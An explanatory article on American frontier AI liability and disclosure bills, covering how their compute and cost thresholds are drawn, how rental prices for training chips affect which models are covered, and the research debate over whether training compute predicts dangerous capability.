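# Capability thresholds and safe harbors in frontier AI liability bills

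## What the bills do and why they limit whom they cover

Frontier AI liability bills are American proposals about what developers of very capable AI models owe the public when those models could contribute to a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. State legislators began writing them in 2024, and federal drafts followed. Most of the bills cover only a few companies. They usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes together with thresholds for the cost of that computation or the developer's annual revenue. A model above the threshold is a frontier model, and its developer has duties that other AI developers do not.

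The consequences of crossing the line vary a great deal. Depending on the bill, a developer may face a new duty of care, gain protection from lawsuits, or have to publish safety documents on pain of a fine. Five state bills come up throughout the debate:

- SB 1047 (California). Legislators introduced it on February 7, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
- SB 53 (California), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.
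- The RAISE Act (New York), short for Responsible AI Safety and Education. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 signed an amendment that replaced its text. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- SB 3444 (Illinois). Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on February 4, 2026. According to the legislature's record of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on May 22.
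- SB 315 (Illinois), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, after a unanimous vote in the state House, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recounts. Its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028.

### Negligence, strict liability, causation and deterrence

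Tort law lets people who suffer a harm sue whoever caused it. Its ordinary standard is negligence, under which a defendant pays for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person would have taken. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of this standard, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a $1 million safety test would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss. Skipping the test would be negligent, because it costs less than the $5 million expected loss it would prevent.

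Under strict liability, a defendant pays whether or not it was careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A developer would owe the $500 million even if it had run every sensible test.

Both rules require causation. The injured person must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Both points are hard to prove in AI cases. A terrorist who used a chatbot might have succeeded with a textbook instead, and the terrorist's own crime comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

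Liability deters harm because a company that expects to pay for the damage it does will spend money to avoid it. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may ignore them when deciding whether to release a model at all. Strict liability makes the developer pay for those accidents too, so it has to consider their cost in that decision.

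### Training compute, open weights and marginal risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to estimate in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 25,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in most of these bills, in about 116 days. Compute does not directly measure what the model can do.

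A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot recall them afterwards. SB 1047 allowed for this by limiting a "full shutdown" to the training of a model and the copies under the developer's control, according to the final text in the policy archive AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

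Liability based on the effect of a release would depend on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. If a new model explains a dangerous procedure no better than existing models, a search engine or a library, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the output looks. The marginal risk is large if the model can guide a novice through steps that previously required years of laboratory experience.

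### Why a legislator would want a line

Suppose a developer is considering two releases. Release A would bring the developer $50 million and society as a whole, including the developer, $400 million, because users get much more out of the model than they pay for. Its expected marginal harm is $100 million, say from a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster. Release B has the same benefits but a 6 percent chance of the same disaster, so its expected marginal harm is $600 million. On average, release A leaves society $300 million better off, and release B leaves it $200 million worse off.

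If the developer must pay for all the harm it causes, it compares earnings of $50 million with an expected liability of $100 million and drops A. It also drops B, where expected liability exceeds earnings by even more. Dropping B is the right result, but society loses A because the developer would bear all of the harm while collecting one eighth of the benefit. Under full liability, a developer that could collect the whole $400 million would release A and hold back B, even if the statute drew no line between them. The mismatch is worst for open-weight releases, since a developer that gives its model away collects very little.

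A line removes liability from some releases and keeps it for others. Everything then depends on where A and B fall:

| Who faces full liability | Release A | Release B | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither release | goes ahead | goes ahead | +$100 million |
| Both releases | stops | stops | $0 |
| Only B | goes ahead | stops | +$300 million |
| Only A | stops | goes ahead | −$200 million |

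The line helps only if it separates the two releases, with B on the liable side. If both fall on the same side, the effect is the same as applying one rule to everybody. A line that covers A but not B is worse than either uniform rule. This could easily happen, because a large general-purpose model with good safeguards may sit above a compute line while a small model specialized in biology sits below it. The totals also depend on the mix of releases. With two releases like B for every one like A, no liability would cost society $100 million, and full liability would again total zero.

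Expected harm should determine whom the bills cover, but nobody can measure it directly from a model, so the bills use features that are easier to measure. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the choice as between a threshold based on cost and computations and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks".

Negligence law could in principle separate A from B by itself. A court that weighed all the benefits would find A reasonable and B unreasonable, and the developer of A would owe nothing. But the developer has to predict that ruling years ahead. The court would rule after a $10 billion disaster, when the risk looks obvious. If the developer thinks a wrong ruling on A is more likely than not, its expected liability exceeds $50 million and it still won't go ahead with A.

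A threshold also keeps the fixed costs of compliance away from companies that pose little danger. Under SB 1047, a covered developer had to write a detailed safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A start-up that expects to earn $2 million from a harmless model will not release it if lawyers and auditors cost $3 million. California's legislators gave a similar reason in the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. They wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

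### When liability deters too little

The example so far has assumed that the developer could pay for a $10 billion disaster. If it instead has $500 million in assets and no insurance, the disaster can cost it at most $500 million, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt. Its expected liability for release B falls to 6 percent of that, or $30 million. It stands to earn $50 million from the release, so it goes ahead.

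On these figures, any developer with less than about $833 million releases B despite full liability, and only a developer with more than $5 billion is deterred from releasing A. Developers in between release A and withhold B, which is the correct outcome. The same legal rule can therefore deter a rich company too much and a poor one too little. This weakens the case for exempting small developers, because the threat of a lawsuit already restrains them least.

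Problems of proof have the same effect. Suppose the developer is rich, but the victims can prove that its model contributed to the disaster in only one case out of twenty. The developer's expected liability for release B drops from $600 million to $30 million, and it again goes ahead. It would break even if victims could prove the model's contribution in one case out of twelve.

SB 1047 contained partial answers to both problems. Courts were to look past the corporate form and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability to its customers. On proof, it required the developer to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's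 actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, back to that model. These clauses would have made it harder to hide assets or evidence. They would not have helped against a developer that had too little money, because the bill did not require insurance. The bill did let the state seek an injunction, which might have helped in that case by stopping a dangerous release before it caused any damage.

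### Bills that add liability, bills that remove it, and disclosure laws

SB 1047 would have increased developers' legal exposure. It prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and it required developers to take reasonable care in designing safeguards. The power to sue for a violation belonged to the state Attorney General, who could seek damages and injunctions. Where a violation caused death, injury or property loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill's duties added to those under other law and did not limit anyone's existing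 rights or remedies, so an injured person could still have brought an ordinary negligence suit.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in a similar form. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* would instead enlarge liability by treating AI systems like other products, with claims such as failure to conform to an express warranty. It would also hold a company that deploys someone else's system liable as a developer if the company materially and substantially changes that system.

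By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) shields a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. This removes liability for carelessness only for the largest harms. In the example, a developer that met these conditions and was merely careless about release B would owe nothing after the $10 billion disaster. A developer that went ahead despite knowing of the 6 percent risk might count as reckless and lose the protection.

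SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 are disclosure laws backed by fines. They require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. SB 315, whose final text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires a yearly independent audit. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, before the amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lowered them. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines, and none of the three laws lets an injured person sue over a breach of the disclosure rules.

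Supporters defend these laws mainly as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy to use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The fines are weak deterrents. A developer that committed one disclosure violation during release B could pay the maximum first fine and still keep $49 million. An ordinary tort suit is still the stronger financial threat in all three states. The statutes leave such suits available, and the published frameworks and test results may make the claims easier to prove.

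## How compute and cost thresholds are drawn

SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the developer to make a reasonable assessment of that cost based on "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A company that owned its chips would therefore have calculated the cost as though it had rented them.

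Illinois's SB 3444 uses the same two figures but joins them with "or". It defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train or "has a compute cost that exceeds $100,000,000". The bill does not specify which prices to use or who calculates the cost.

### What "and" and "or" do

The choice of word matters for any training run that is over one line and under the other:

| Training run | SB 1047 ("and") | SB 3444 ("or") |
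|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | covered | covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $80 million | not covered | covered |
| 6 × 10^25 operations, $150 million | not covered | covered |
| 6 × 10^25 operations, $80 million | not covered | not covered |

California's SB 1047 limited its duties to developers whose models met both the compute and cost thresholds. Illinois's SB 3444 covers models that meet either one, so its immunity is available to more developers. A developer near the cost threshold would want a low cost estimate under the California bill, to avoid its duties, and a high one under the Illinois bill, to be eligible for immunity.

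Changes in the price of computing also affect the two tests differently. If prices fall far enough, an "and" test no longer covers a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, but an "or" test still does because of the run's size. If prices rise, an "or" test begins to cover smaller runs that have become expensive. An "and" test never covers a run below 10^26 operations, whatever it costs.

### Counting the operations

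A developer can estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are words and word fragments. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, then about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the model.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula gives:

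6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches the figure Meta reported and is 38 percent of the threshold. Meta would have crossed 10^26 by training the same model on just over 41 trillion tokens.

The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. One of its examples, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would incorrectly give 4.1 × 10^25. With three times as many tokens, the incorrect figure would exceed the 10^26 threshold, while the correct one would be 4 percent of it.

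Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason better, and SB 1047 did not specify whether those operations counted towards the original model's total. SB 53 later settled this for California by including the developer's subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in the total.

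SB 1047 counted integer and floating-point operations equally at any precision. Recent chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore do the same number of operations in about half the time, which lowers the cost without changing the count.

### Pricing the operations

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. Its rated peak is about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and large training runs often sustain around 40 percent of that. One chip then does 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million.

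The same run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million if the price is $1.44 an hour. At any lower price, a run of just over 10^26 operations doesn't meet a test that requires both more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. At higher prices, every run over 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost requirement makes no difference.

H100 prices have usually been well above $1.44. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from a firm that researches the chip industry, includes a price history that combines several parts of the rental market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports prices for one-year contracts, which rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026 as demand for AI services grew. More recent figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)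 and from Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, who tracks the prices that cloud companies post publicly. The last column applies each price to 69 million H100 chip-hours:

| Date | Type of price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Composite (SemiAnalysis) | $4.44 | $308 million |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $118 million |
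| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million |
| October 2026 | Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $190 million |
| October 2026 | Advertised rates (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $245 million |
| November 2026 | Posted, reserved in advance (Sarı) | $3.26 | $226 million |
| November 2026 | Posted, on demand (Sarı) | $3.92 | $272 million |

Contract prices came closest to the break-even price in October 2025, when the middle half of those recorded by SemiAnalysis ran from $1.45 to $1.95. About a quarter of contracts were therefore at or below $1.45. At that price, 10^26 operations would have cost $101 million.

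Newer chips make the cost line matter more. Nvidia's B200 has a rated peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If training sustains 40 percent of that, 10^26 operations take 31 million chip-hours, and the break-even price rises to $3.24 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis put the composite B200 price at $3.68 in April 2026, at which the run would cost $114 million. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed, the cost would drop to $57 million, and SB 1047 would not cover the model even though it was over the compute line. At the posted on-demand price of $7.99 that Sarı found in November, the same 8-bit run would cost $123 million, and the model would be covered.

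Under an "or" test, the chip price used can also determine whether a model below the compute threshold is covered. Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 training operations take about 26 million chip-hours on H100s. At the composite price of $4.77 per chip-hour for the second quarter of 2024, that compute costs $126 million, which would make Llama a frontier model under SB 3444 even though it is far below 10^26 operations. At the contract prices in the same price history, $2.20 to $2.50 per chip-hour, it costs $58 million to $66 million, and Llama would not be covered.

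### The objection that developers assess their own costs

Opponents of SB 1047 objected that a vague, self-assessed cost was a poor basis for legal duties. Market data partly support this objection. The bill did not define the "average" price, and SemiAnalysis found that most rentals by value are made under privately negotiated contracts. Posted prices may differ from what customers pay, and they often change only after contract prices do. Posted prices also vary widely. In November 2026, Sarı found on-demand listings for the H200, a successor to the H100, ranging from $2.09 an hour at one provider to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure.

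A developer could also manipulate its estimate through the chip speed it assumes. If it divided 10^26 operations by the H100's rated peak speed, rather than the speed it expected to achieve, it would get only 28 million chip-hours. At $2.74 an hour, its estimate would be $76 million instead of $190 million.

The requirement that the assessment be reasonable limits this. Engineers know that large training runs do not reach the rated peak, so a developer would struggle to defend the $76 million figure if the Attorney General sued. A choice between contract and posted prices would be easier to defend, but on H100s it would rarely have changed the result. Both October 2026 prices put the run far above $100 million. The choice could determine whether an efficient run on newer chips exceeds $100 million, as in the B200 example.

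The bill's supporters could also point out that self-assessment kept the state out of the decision to start training. If an agency had needed to approve every cost estimate, the bill would have looked more like a licensing system. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that SB 1047 created such a system.

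Fixing the price at the start of training protected developers from later changes in the market. If a run cost $95 million at first-day prices, a 40 percent price rise halfway through would not have made it a covered model. The maximum penalties also depended on average cloud prices, but the California Legislature did not let developers make that calculation themselves.

### Where 10^26 came from

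The compute threshold came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but by then 10^26 had become a standard starting point for state bills.

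SB 1047, introduced about three months after the order, used the order's general threshold and had no separate biological one. It also defined a large computing cluster much as the order did, as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

SB 1047's drafters needed a number that developers could know before training, because many of the bill's duties started then. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Developers can estimate compute at that stage, but they can't yet measure the model's abilities. Cloud companies could also estimate compute from a customer's order, and the bill required them to check whether a customer renting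 enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so.

Because of this timing, a developer that planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then decided to train for longer could cross the 10^26 threshold without having done the preparatory work. A cautious developer would either comply from the start or keep the run below the threshold.

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to exceed the compute used to train any existing model. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that amount, and considered it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. The following month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with more than a third of the threshold amount.

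A compute threshold above the frontier has the advantage of not covering any existing model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three levels. According to the paper, 10^26 FLOP was above the frontier at the time, and new models at that level may have abilities that are hard to predict. Models at 10^25, then the frontier, might already have dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but could impose unnecessary burdens. The paper recommends using compute mainly as a first filter to find models that need closer evaluation.

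### Who could move the line

Any fixed threshold would go out of date, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw two ways this could happen. Better data and model designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, so the threshold would be too high. Models at 10^26 might also turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models of 10^27 to 10^29 operations existed. The regulator would then be overwhelmed with models that did not matter. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and a 95th-percentile forecast of 148.

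The committee therefore added a power to update the compute figures. The final bill gave this power to California's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue new regulations by January 1, 2027 and every year afterwards. The agency could reset the 10^26 threshold and the separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models. If it missed the first deadline, the original figures stayed in force until it acted.

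Opponents feared that a future regulator would use this power to extend the bill to start-ups and academic researchers. Supporters replied that the agency could not change the dollar figures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, capitalizes the "AND" between the two tests to emphasize that a model had to meet both.

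The supporters were right on this point. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^20 operations, a model would still have needed more than $100 million of computing to be covered. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100 chip-hour, $100 million buys about 5.3 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have roughly halved the size of the smallest covered run, but it could not have covered a start-up spending $5 million.

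The agency had less discretion than critics suggested. The California Legislature required the new thresholds to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to apply to models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm. The committee's June version had said "greatest risk". The change gave the agency more room, because several generations of models could pose a significant risk even if only the newest posed the greatest. The agency also had to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and comments from academics, industry and the open-source community.

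A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations before they took effect. Its members included one person from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and experts in AI safety, weapons and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

The fixed cost threshold reassured start-ups but also created a gap. If chips became cheap enough, a dangerous model could cost less than $100 million to train, and no regulation could bring it under the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the legislature might then have to act. In the B200 example with 8-bit arithmetic and a price of $3.68, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so the agency could not have extended the bill to models trained with between 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

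Inflation would have widened the gap. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures every year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, $100 million becomes about $116 million after five years. Computing can get cheaper while consumer prices rise. For example, SemiAnalysis' composite H100 price fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

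California's SB 53 dropped the training-cost test in SB 1047, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and added a revenue test for its heavier duties. It also gave regulators less power, since the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Illinois's SB 3444 has no procedure for updating its figures. Its $100 million cost threshold is not indexed, so inflation would gradually lower it in real terms. A model needs to exceed only one of the bill's compute and cost thresholds to be covered, so cheaper chips would not exclude any model above 10^26 operations.

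## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

A threshold of 10^26 operations is useful only if models above it are generally more dangerous than models below it. Researchers debated this in 2024, while California's legislators were amending SB 1047, and three papers published that year shaped the debate. All three came out before reasoning models and cheap Chinese open-weight models changed how much capability a developer could get from a given amount of compute.

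### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called compute the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. They argued that extra compute lowers a model's loss, its average error when predicting text it has not seen, in a regular relationship known as a scaling law. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage because it is more useful to criminals and more people come to rely on it.

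Compute is also easy to estimate in advance, and a cloud company can check the estimate without learning the model's design. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model unless it also improves its methods.

Heim and Koessler conceded that some high-compute models may be harmless and some low-compute models dangerous. They therefore wanted a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to inform which precautions a developer must take. A law could require precautions at the threshold as a stopgap if developers could drop those that proved unnecessary.

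Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared compute thresholds with two alternatives. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as carrying out a particular kind of cyberattack. A risk threshold sets the acceptable level of risk. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack above a certain cost by more than a set number of percentage points. American aviation guidance sets a risk threshold for failures that prevent safe flight, whose probability should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

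Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds the best in principle, but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company should release a model. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. Compute would be used to select which models to examine.

SB 1047 used its compute threshold as more than a filter, because some of its precautions applied before training began, regardless of later test results. Illinois's SB 3444 uses the same threshold to offer immunity, so developers can gain protection for the models that the filter marks as most likely to be dangerous. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how judges and regulators might also treat compute as a proxy for risk under existing law.

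### Hooker's objection

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, July 2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere at the time, pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over some other figure, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

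Much of Hooker's evidence came from a public leaderboard of open models. Over two years, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Falcon 180B, for example, scored well below Llama-3 8B.

These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon therefore had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still outperformed it, so the comparison supports Hooker's point, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

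Defenders of the thresholds replied that smaller models beat larger ones behind the frontier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that this sometimes happens but notes that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Compute can rank one year's leading models fairly well and still fail as a fixed threshold, because developers get more capability from the same number of operations each year.

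Hooker also complained that the American threshold addressed only hypothetical future risks because no deployed model met it. About seven months later, in February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

### Better algorithms and better data

A developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations by improving the model's design and training method, or by choosing better text to train it on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two effects. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

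Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute that 2019 methods required, an improvement of roughly 1.9 times a year. At that rate, after three years, a model trained just below a fixed compute threshold would match one that had originally needed almost seven times the threshold.

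The experiment stopped at 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in the bills, so the result may not hold at that scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which have room to absorb poor text. Better model designs may help large models more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements do little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Such improvements would favor developers who already have the most compute, and models trained below the threshold would gain dangerous capabilities more slowly.

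Heim and Koessler had expected efficiency gains to gradually weaken the link between training compute and capability. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a legal threshold gives developers another reason to look for efficient methods. The commercial reason is much stronger, though, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips wants to use fewer of them with or without a legal threshold.

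Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that progress need not be gradual. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are its models immediately after pretraining. Log-perplexity is a measure of loss that falls as a model assigns higher probabilities to the words and symbols that actually come next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

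Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed pretraining losses for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of models released since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

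How this affects a compute threshold depends on the cause. If OpenAI just used far more compute, its newer models are further above the threshold and the proxy works as intended. If it learned to get a lower loss from the same compute, other developers may eventually reach that loss with compute below the threshold. METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

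gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mixed explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made use of the extra chips it had by then. On that account, part of the jump is a one-time catch-up. The measurement itself is also open to question, because the sample of code was small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though it considers this unlikely.

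### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Heim and Koessler advised leaving this stage out of the compute count. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26, while its official count hardly changed.

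*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI put the later step from o3 to GPT-5 at about 7 points on that index.

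The same data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 happened after pretraining. A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may distort the comparison with GPT-4, but GPT-4o and o3 are close enough in date to avoid most of that problem.

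Further evidence comes from the timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. On the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the two companies began large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, that would explain the gap.

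DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that later training can take little compute. In January 2025, it trained its model R1 from an earlier one, V3. An experimental version called R1-Zero used reinforcement learning alone, and its score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during that training. DeepSeek later reported that the R1 work took about 147,000 chip-hours, against 2.8 million for V3. SB 53 counts operations from later training, but such a stage would raise the total by only about 5 percent.

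Some developers now use far more compute on training after pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as having used about as much compute as pretraining. Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore this later stage no longer fits models like that, and SB 53's broader count is the better rule. However, counting operations still doesn't measure how much each one adds to a model's abilities.

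### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it spends more computation on each question, either by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and keeping the most common one. DeepSeek tried the second method with R1-Zero on the same mathematics competition. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem raised the score from 71.0 to 86.7 percent with no additional training compute.

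Hooker made this objection in 2024, before the first widely used reasoning models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats heavy computation at the time of use as one of the loopholes in compute thresholds. Such computation has since become a major part of how people use AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

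The benefits of extra computation are limited. Majority voting works when a problem has one short answer that a program can compare across attempts, which is rarely true of a laboratory procedure. The user must also pay for every attempt, which a well-funded group could afford more easily than a lone attacker. A developer that keeps its model closed could refuse to serve either, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot limit how long someone else runs it.

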